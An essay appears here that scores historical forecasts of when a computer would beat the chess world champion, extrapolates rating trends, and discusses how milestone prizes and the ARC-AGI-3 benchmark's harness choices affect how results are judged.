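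The best single source for expert opinion is a poll from the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players said when they expected a program to beat the champion. Levy and Monty Newborn printed the answers in a book, and a summary appeared in the chess newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). The mean was 2005, excluding those who answered "never". Whitley judged the median to be about 2000. He listed five answers: 1994 from Hsu, 1995 from Larry Kaufman, 2000 from Hyatt, 2014 from Levy and "never" from David Cahlander. Levy's answer was 20 years later than the date his graph gave, so he evidently did not trust the graph.

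John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, came close at about the same time. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, a draft filed in June 1989, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that known techniques and expected advances in hardware would produce, within ten years, a program able to beat the champion "under normal match conditions". He added that it would probably use special chess hardware. Deep Blue used such hardware and won in 1997, eight years after the draft.

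Deep Thought's success made forecasters bolder. In February 1990, Compute! magazine reported that Jim Adams of the ACM had predicted a computer would be world champion within four years. That October, Hsu and three colleagues wrote in Scientific American that their next machine would prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992". *Ray Kurzweil*, a page on the AI prediction website AGIRecord, quotes the inventor as forecasting in 1990 that a computer would win by 1998. The page is a weak source for his exact wording, but it names the book it quotes, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*.

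Others had become more doubtful. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) summarises a panel at an AI conference in Sydney where Marsland and Schaeffer spoke. Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within a decade and a 12-game match within 25 years. Schaeffer, who had co-signed the foreword's "few years" forecast only the year before, thought conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He said it was still easy to set up a position that a computer would not understand at all, even if it ran a thousand times faster.

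The event a forecast names matters as much as the date. Marsland's second forecast cannot be checked because no champion has played a computer over 12 games, but most people would say he was too cautious.

The newsgroup thread of March 1993 contained more forecasts, mostly from people who were not building chess machines. One contributor pointed out that "defeat" might mean a single game or a whole match. He and another contributor guessed 1996 for a single game, which was right. For a match, the guesses ran from 1994 to 2020, and one person said never.

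The table lists the forecasts that can be scored. Errors are differences between calendar years, and "too early" means that the forecast year was before the year the event happened.

| Forecaster | Date made | Stage or event | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berliner | August 1982 | World champion | About 1990 | May 1997 | 7 years too early |
| Hyatt | August 1982 | World champion | By 2002 | May 1997 | None; 5 years to spare |
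| Levy | 1986 | World champion | 1994 | May 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Kasparov | January 1988 | A win over a grandmaster (not a stage of the prize) | 2000 or later | September 1988 | At least 12 years too late |
| Hsu | Mid-1989 | World champion | 1994 | May 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Kaufman | Mid-1989 | World champion | 1995 | May 1997 | 2 years too early |
| Hyatt | Mid-1989 | World champion | 2000 | May 1997 | 3 years too late |
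| Levy | Mid-1989 | World champion | 2014 | May 1997 | 17 years too late |
| Edmonton poll, median | Mid-1989 | World champion | About 2000 | May 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Edmonton poll, mean | Mid-1989 | World champion | 2005 | May 1997 | 8 years too late |
| McCarthy | June 1989 | World champion | By 1999 | May 1997 | None; 2 years to spare |
| Adams | Early 1990 | World champion | By early 1994 | May 1997 | 3 years too early |
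| Hsu and colleagues | October 1990 | World champion | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | May 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | World champion | By 1998 | May 1997 | None; 1 year to spare |
| Matthew Phelps | March 1993 | World champion class | Early 1994 | May 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Steven Edwards | By March 1993 | World champion, by match or rating | By the end of 1995 | May 1997 | 2 years too early |
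| Paul Hsieh | March 1993 | World champion | About 1996 | May 1997 | 1 year too early |
| Roy Eassa | March 1993 | World champion | 2003 | May 1997 | 6 years too late |
| Abhay Thorat | March 1993 | World champion | 2008 | May 1997 | 11 years too late |
| Hyatt | March 1993 | World champion | 2010–2020 | May 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late |
| Don Wedding | March 1993 | World champion | 2020 | May 1997 | 23 years too late |

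Hyatt's forecast was easier to get right than Berliner's, because "within 20 years" of 1982 covers every year up to 2002, while "about 1990" covers only two or three years. The forecast by Hsu and colleagues also looks worse in the table because of its wording. "Perhaps as soon as" gives the earliest date they thought possible, and their best guess may have been a year or two later.

Nobody in the table made a dated forecast of the first two stages. The nearest thing is a $50 bet by Steven Edwards, a programmer, in 1985 that a program would gain the 200 rating points needed to become a USCF senior master before the end of 1990. He won when Hitech reached that level. He then bet his winnings that a program would reach world champion level, another 400 points or so higher, by the end of 1995, and lost.

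Forecasts did not improve as the event came nearer. In 1993, when Deep Blue was already under development, the predicted dates for a match spanned 26 years. Hsieh was off by only a year, but he was willing to bet that Deep Blue would not be the winner. He expected a commercial program on better hardware to win.

Hyatt is the clearest case of a forecaster whose predictions got worse. He first expected a win by 2002 at the latest, then in 2000, and then between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and is lost in others. He could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search deeply enough to do so. He also doubted that Deep Blue would reach its planned depth of 14 plies. He described the pawn problem correctly, but he was wrong to assume that a machine had to solve it before it could win, because it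 was enough for the champion to make a few more mistakes than the machine.

The dates differed mainly because forecasters disagreed about what would make programs stronger. Those who expected more speed to produce more strength, like Hsu's team, gave early dates, while those who thought a program needed much better chess knowledge, like Hyatt and Schaeffer, gave late dates or none.

### Which forecasts survive?

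The table is not a fair sample of what people believed. Newspapers quoted people with a stake in the subject, such as Berliner and Hyatt, who both worked on chess programs. Hsu's team was describing a machine it was still building, and such descriptions seldom give cautious completion dates. Hyatt also accounts for three rows, and Hsu and Levy for two each, so the rows are far from independent.

Later writers select further from the published forecasts. Whitley had 43 answers and repeated five, including the extreme answer, "never". The other four average 2001, four years earlier than the mean of the whole poll, so anyone who saw only the forecasts from the famous names would have thought the experts as a whole more optimistic than they were.

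People probably also remembered the forecasts as more consistent than they were. On 10 May 1997, the day before the deciding game, the computer scientist Joseph Traub wrote to a mailing list that the predictions had been for a machine champion by the late 1990s. Some had, but the mean answer at Edmonton was 2005. Of the eight people in the 1993 thread who gave a date for a match or ruled one out, four named a year after 2000 and a fifth said never.

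The poll is better evidence than any of the individual quotations because its organisers recorded the answers before anyone knew which would prove right. However, its respondents were attending a computer chess championship and may have been more hopeful than chess players in general.

Soon after the New York match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of these predictions and measured how close they came. He compared them with extrapolations from the number of positions a machine examined per second and from the yearly gain in playing strength. The first two Fredkin stages allow a simple version of the second extrapolation.

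### A straight line from the end of 1988

An observer in December 1988 who knew the first two thresholds and when machines crossed them could have tried to date the third stage. Some accounts date Belle's master rank to the U.S. Open of August 1983, and Deep Thought qualified for its award five and a quarter years later, in November 1988. Hsu had just estimated Kasparov's strength in AIList Digest at 2830 to 2860 on the USCF scale, so the midpoint, 2845, is a reasonable target.

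rate = (2500 − 2200) / 5.25 = 57 points a year

time left = (2845 − 2500) / 57 = 6.0 years

The line reaches Kasparov in late 1994, about two and a half years before Deep Blue beat him.

The observer might object that the thresholds are not measurements of strength. Deep Thought had performed at 2660, well above 2500. For Belle, the history of Cray Blitz published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 2250. With those figures:

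rate = (2660 − 2250) / 5.25 = 78 points a year

time left = (2845 − 2660) / 78 = 2.4 years

Now the date is spring 1991, six years too early. Using more information has made the forecast worse.

Both of Belle's figures can be improved. Its highest rating was more probably 2203, and it had probably passed 2200 by the beginning of 1983. The next table shows how much the choice of figures matters. All the lines end in November 1988.

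| Belle | Deep Thought | Points a year | Line reaches 2845 | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2200, August 1983 | 2500, the threshold | 57 | Late 1994 | 2.5 |
| 2200, January 1983 | 2500, the threshold | 51 | Summer 1995 | 2 |
| 2250, August 1983 | 2660, performance | 78 | Spring 1991 | 6 |
| 2203, January 1983 | 2660, performance | 78 | Spring 1991 | 6 |
| 2203, January 1983 | 2551, rating | 60 | Autumn 1993 | 3.5 |

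Correcting Belle's record changes the projected date little, since the lower rating and the earlier date cancel out. The rating used for Deep Thought matters much more. The last line is the most consistent because it compares one published rating with another, but it also gives a date years too early.

Random error in Deep Thought's 25 games cannot explain the miss. Its performance rating had a standard error of about 66 points. If its true strength was two standard errors lower, at 2528, the corrected line still reaches Kasparov's rating in mid-1994. The uncertainty in Hsu's conversion of Kasparov's rating matters even less, since using 2830 or 2860 instead of 2845 moves the late-1994 date by about three months either way.

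The lines were about as accurate as the experts. The median forecast at Edmonton, made six months after Deep Thought qualified, was about three years too late, while the line through the thresholds was two and a half years too early.

### Would more points have helped?

A straight line fits any two points, even if progress between them was uneven. Computers' playing strength rose in jumps, when somebody finished a new machine, and Berliner's figures show how misleading a short period can be. In October 1985 Hitech set a computer record of 2233, only 30 points above Belle's rating of early 1983. That is a gain of 11 points a year, and at that rate a machine would not have reached 2845 until about 2040. Over the next three years the record rose to 2551, or by about 103 points a year.

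Over a longer period the jumps average out. Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase, put programs' ratings at roughly 1400 in 1970. Creative Computing (1984) put the strongest just above 1600 in 1974. Hsu and colleagues reported that programs passed 2000 in 1979. These three points, with Belle's 2203 and Deep Thought's 2660, lie close to a straight line. A least-squares fit rises 70 points a year and reaches 2845 in late 1991.

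So a careful observer with 18 years of data would have misdated the last stage by more than five years. The trend was close to a straight line up to 1988, but progress then slowed. The 1997 match score implies that Deep Blue was 58 points stronger than Kasparov, whose rating of 2820 converts to about 2905 on the American scale. That would put Deep Blue at about 2963, which is 303 points above Deep Thought's performance in 1988, a gain of 36 points a year. Because both estimates rest on match-length samples, that rate has an error of about 14 points a year, but even at the top of the range the machines were improving more slowly than before.

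The threshold line came closer than the others because it understated how fast the machines had improved, which happened to offset part of the later slowdown. Belle cleared its threshold by three points and Deep Thought by 160, but the calculation treats both as exactly at their thresholds and so leaves out 157 points of progress. If Deep Thought's makers had entered a weaker version that passed with 2505, the threshold line would have been accurate about the past and given the same date.

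### A moving champion

Kasparov also improved, from a FIDE rating of about 2760 in 1988 to 2820 in 1997. If computers gained 57 points a year, his improvement moves the forecast from late 1994 to late 1995. If they gained 78, it adds about nine months.

Part of the rise in the champion's rating was visible by 1990. In October of that year, Hsu and colleagues predicted that their next machine would reach 3400, which they described as 500 points above Kasparov's record. This implies a record of about 2900 on the American scale. But an observer in 1988 had little reason to expect the rise. Bobby Fischer was rated 2780 when he retired in the 1970s, according to Creative Computing, so the top rating had been roughly the same for more than a decade. The target also depended on who held the title, and a weaker player could have taken it from Kasparov before 1997.

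### The machine that was due in 1992

The delay in building Deep Blue explains more. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected the successor to Deep Thought to play its first game in 1992. They planned for it to use 1,000 chips, each searching at least three million moves a second, and to examine more than a billion positions a second in all. The full Deep Blue first played under tournament conditions in February 1996, about four years late, and its makers took another 15 months to produce the version that won.

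No one could have predicted this from the ratings of Belle and Deep Thought. Deep Thought was a student project, small enough for its makers to improve it from one tournament to the next. Its successor needed hundreds of copies of a new chip and a company to pay for them. Different teams with different machines won the first two stages, but by 1990 the date of the third depended largely on the schedule of one project at IBM.

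The makers based their forecast on speed. If each six-fold gain in speed adds 200 rating points, a relation Hsu also used to compare Deep Thought with Hitech, a thousand-fold increase adds about 770 points, close to the 800 that Hsu and colleagues predicted. Adding 800 to a starting rating of 2600 gives the 3400 they announced. A player with that rating would score about 95 per cent against Kasparov.

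The planned machine was never built, but we can test the rule on the one that played. Marsland and Björnsson credited Deep Blue with searching 50 to 100 billion positions for each move. At three minutes a move, that is about 280 to 560 million positions a second, or 370 to 740 times Deep Thought's speed. The rule then predicts a gain of 660 to 740 points and a score of more than 5 out of 6 against a Kasparov rated 2905, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. If the published speed was too high and the machine searched only 100 million positions a second, the rule still predicts 4.8.

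Extra speed was evidently worth less than it had been in the 1970s. Before the match, Marsland and Björnsson had written that each additional ply brings a smaller benefit than the last. Mednis had made much the same point in 1982 with his comparison with runners, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it, because computers can still pass the champion after their progress has slowed a great deal.

Schaeffer's 1991 warning also seems more accurate than his phrase "a long time" suggests. He had said the field was neglecting chess knowledge, and Deep Blue's makers spent most of the time between the two matches working on that knowledge instead of relying on speed alone.

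### A champion who would play

A program could raise its rating gradually over many tournaments, but the last stage required the champion to play a match, and some people doubted that he would. In the thread started by Phelps and Whitley, Paul Rubin answered "never" for a match because he saw no reason for a champion to accept one once machines had begun to win single games and were visibly getting stronger. Schaeffer had met the problem with his draughts program Chinook, and he wrote in *Checkers* that preparing to challenge the world champion had revealed several obstacles that seemed to apply directly to chess.

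Kasparov was willing to play computers, even after he had won the 1996 match. Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, already considered it fortunate that the champion would play them. The prize money in New York must have helped.

Waiting for a match explains little of the error. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that the team spent "seven long years" preparing for the return match of 1996, so the delay came from developing the machine rather than from Kasparov. Deep Blue lost that match. If it later became strong enough to win, it waited at most 15 months for its next opportunity, and its makers used that time to improve it.

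A machine can also win a six-game match while it is still slightly weaker than the champion, whereas the straight line estimates when the two are equal. Levy concluded in his 1997 review that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, but did not place it clearly first. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI progress, likewise notes that the win does not imply a higher Elo rating than Kasparov's. On the Swedish list of chess computers that it cites, the best machine first passed the best human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka stood at 2902 and Kasparov at 2851. The list did not include Deep Blue, and its scale may not match FIDE's exactly. But if machines did become stronger than the best human in 2006, the line from the thresholds was more than 11 years early, and the line from measured strength about 15.

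## Why are some milestones easier to judge than others?

A milestone is easier to judge when the rules specify which fact decides it and someone other than the prize-giver produces that fact. Forecasters call the stated test a resolution criterion. The USCF calculated the ratings for the first two chess awards, and the score of a match decided the third. In the 1980s the Fredkin Foundation also offered a prize for a mathematical discovery by a computer, but a committee would have had to decide whether a computer had made one.

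| Criterion | Example | What people can dispute | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold on an outside body's scale | Master rank, grandmaster-level performance | Which number counts, and under what conditions the entrant earned it | Weaknesses that an average hides |
| Victory over a named opponent | The match of May 1997 | Who the champion is, what counts as a match, whether the machine had help | Which side is stronger |
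| The verdict of a committee | The mathematics prize | What the words in the rules mean | How close a failed entry came |

When a milestone is defined by a rating threshold, disputes shift to how the rating is calculated, as with Cray Blitz's five-game rating and the choice of Deep Thought's 25 games. A rating is also an average, and Deep Thought's did not show its weakness in quiet positions. However, anyone can repeat the calculation years later if the game records survive.

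A match result needs no calculation, but how hard it is to get one depends on the world champion's form and willingness to play. Nobody can repeat a match on demand either, so after IBM retired Deep Blue, it remained unclear whether the computer was stronger than Kasparov.

### The prize for a mathematical discovery

The mathematics prize did not yet have rules when Amarel announced it in January 1984. Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas, AAAI's president-elect, was to head the committee that would write them. Its 11 other members included the mathematicians Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein and the computer scientist John McCarthy. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon promised that AI researchers and mathematicians would review whether the criteria were adequate.

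According to *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, published by the American Mathematical Society (AMS), the foundation asked the society in the mid-1980s to appoint a formal prize committee and take over the awards, which by then numbered three. The Leibniz Prize, which best matches the 1984 announcement, was for the proof of a "substantial" theorem in which a computer had played a major role. The Milestone Prize rewarded foundational work on theorem proving by computer, and the Current Prize rewarded promising research still in progress. The AMS gives no sum for any of them. Amarel described the chess award as "a similar prize", which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the main mathematics award was also $100,000.

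To win the Leibniz Prize, a result had to be a candidate for one of the major AMS prizes, or even for a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. Its proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of classical theorems, such as the fundamental theorem of algebra, were when they first appeared. The computer's role could not be "mere auxiliary". The rules stated that this requirement was hard to define and listed contributions that would meet it, including new techniques, original definitions and useful intermediate results, but also allowed for others "that cannot be foreseen today".

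That last clause is sensible, since nobody can describe a discovery in advance. But it meant that a program's makers could not determine for themselves whether they had won, whereas Deep Thought's team could do so before announcing its claim.

A committee might have disagreed about some well-known computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer worked through a huge number of cases. The theorem was famous enough, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that people devised the strategy that reduced the problem to those cases, and that the computer contributed speed rather than ideas. A strict committee would probably have called the computer's role auxiliary.

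In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years. The computer clearly played a major role, but it is much less clear whether the theorem was important enough for a leading American Mathematical Society prize.

Better technology has removed one source of disagreement. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, lets a committee decide whether such a proof is correct without relying on referees. A team led by Johan Commelin used it to check a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. However, a committee would still have to judge whether a theorem is substantial and how much a computer contributed to its discovery. In this case, Clausen and Scholze came up with the theorem, and the computer mainly checked their reasoning.

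Recent claims for AI would fit the criteria better. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that if removing any single link can't split a network, the network has a set of loops that covers each link exactly twice. If the proof is correct and the model found its main ideas, a committee would only have to decide whether the theorem was important enough.

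By then the Leibniz Prize could no longer be claimed. AMS lists no winner, and in its notice, as it stood in May 2024, it reported that the prizes had lost their financial support and that it had no plans for further awards. There is no sign that anyone has claimed or revived the prize since.

The two smaller prizes did find winners:

| Prize | Year | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 1983 | Hao Wang |
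| Milestone | 1984 | J. Alan Robinson |
| Milestone | 1991 | Woody Bledsoe |
| Current | 1983 | Lawrence Wos, Steven Winker |
| Current | 1991 | Robert Boyer, J Strother Moore |

Bledsoe received an award from the foundation whose rules committee he had headed. AMS had appointed the judges by 1991, and his work on theorem proving made him an obvious candidate, but the field was evidently small enough that someone who helped write the rules could also win a prize.

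A committee-judged prize that was never awarded is hard to interpret. The Leibniz Prize may have gone unclaimed because no computer deserved it, or because the money ran out before one did. We can't know how the committee would have judged EQP or GPT-5.6 Sol, because it never met to consider them. But if the foundation had closed the chess prize in 1987, we could still tell from Deep Thought's games that it met the second condition a year later.

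The AMS has recently re-established an annual $5,000 prize for formal verification, the field Lean belongs to, with support from the AI for Math Fund. A committee selects this winner too, but its task is easier because the prize goes to the people named as authors on influential published work. The judges do not have to decide whether the computer or the people had the ideas.

### One model, two scores

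A threshold can still be hard to judge when the organization that maintains the scale has more than one way of measuring. In *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a test of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline.

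On 3 September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. A harness is the software that passes information between the test and the model and determines what the model can retain from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra could retain only what it wrote in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, a process called compaction, so that Astra could use its earlier work.

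ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

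With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra with reasoning off scored 34 points more than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The foundation treats the Standard figure as a fair comparison because every company's model plays through the same simple interface. In its view, results with the adapter instead show how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness.

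OpenAI had argued for those features five weeks earlier, in a July post. It complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, though the company had an obvious interest in higher scores. Its customers use the model with its memory intact, and a test that discards the model's earlier plans partly measures how well it takes notes.

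The foundation's position is reasonable too, because when each company brings its own software, a difference between two scores may come from the software rather than the model. In chess, the entrant was the whole machine, including its special chips and opening book, so the USCF had no reason to separate the contributions of its parts. People now want to know how good the model is on its own, but there is no single answer if its performance depends so heavily on how its memory works.

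Mixing the two figures is misleading. TNW reported that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the Standard harness. TNW admitted it had published the same comparison. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, but ARC Prize documents both approaches in its open-source testing repository.

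The human results also depend on definitions. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. Both can be true because the first figure measures whether people can finish the games and the second measures how few actions they need. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but it did so with the adapter.

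Strands Agents' later *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 per cent. The higher figure comes from the toolkit's maker, not from ARC Prize. If it is correct, models with very different official scores can both come close to 100 per cent with the right software, and the adapter score will no longer help to rank them.

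If someone had offered a prize in March for a score of 90 per cent without specifying the harness, Astra would have won it by one official measurement and missed it by 27 points on the other. Specifying the harness would have prevented a dispute over the result, but it would not have broadened what the test measures. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

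### Did the money change the work?

The Fredkin money probably had little effect on when machines reached the three stages. Belle was already winning computer championships before the offer, so Thompson and Condon cannot have started because of the prize. The $10,000 for Deep Thought was twice what its makers had spent, not counting the chips the Pentagon paid for, but it came to only $2,000 each.

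The final prize was smaller still compared with the work behind it. There is no reliable figure for Deep Blue's total cost, but the $100,000 prize went to three IBM employees, and a one-third share spread over seven years is less than $5,000 a year. That is well below an engineer's salary, even before counting the chips. Because the money went to its employees, IBM had no reason to budget for the prize. According to the Computer History Museum, the company was interested because defeating the world champion would bring it recognition. IBM estimated that the publicity it gained was worth $500 million, 5,000 times the prize.

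None of the builders seems to have said publicly that the money influenced them. Hsu promptly announced that Deep Thought had qualified, which shows that his team wanted the award, but they could have wanted it as much for the honour as for the money.

The foundation's support for competitions such as the Fredkin Masters Open may have mattered more than the $10,000 prize, because programmers could do without the money more easily than they could find games against strong players.

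Bledsoe had hoped that the mathematics prize would encourage people to use computers in research. The Milestone Prize could hardly have encouraged Wang or Robinson to do so, since they had done their best-known work on theorem proving about two decades before they received it.

A prize can also influence what its winners publish. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first $37,500 milestone prize for the leading open-source entries at a fixed date in its competition, and the top entry included its code and a written explanation. No known version of the Fredkin terms required anything similar. If the final prize had required publication of the machine's logs, Kasparov would not have had to ask IBM for them.
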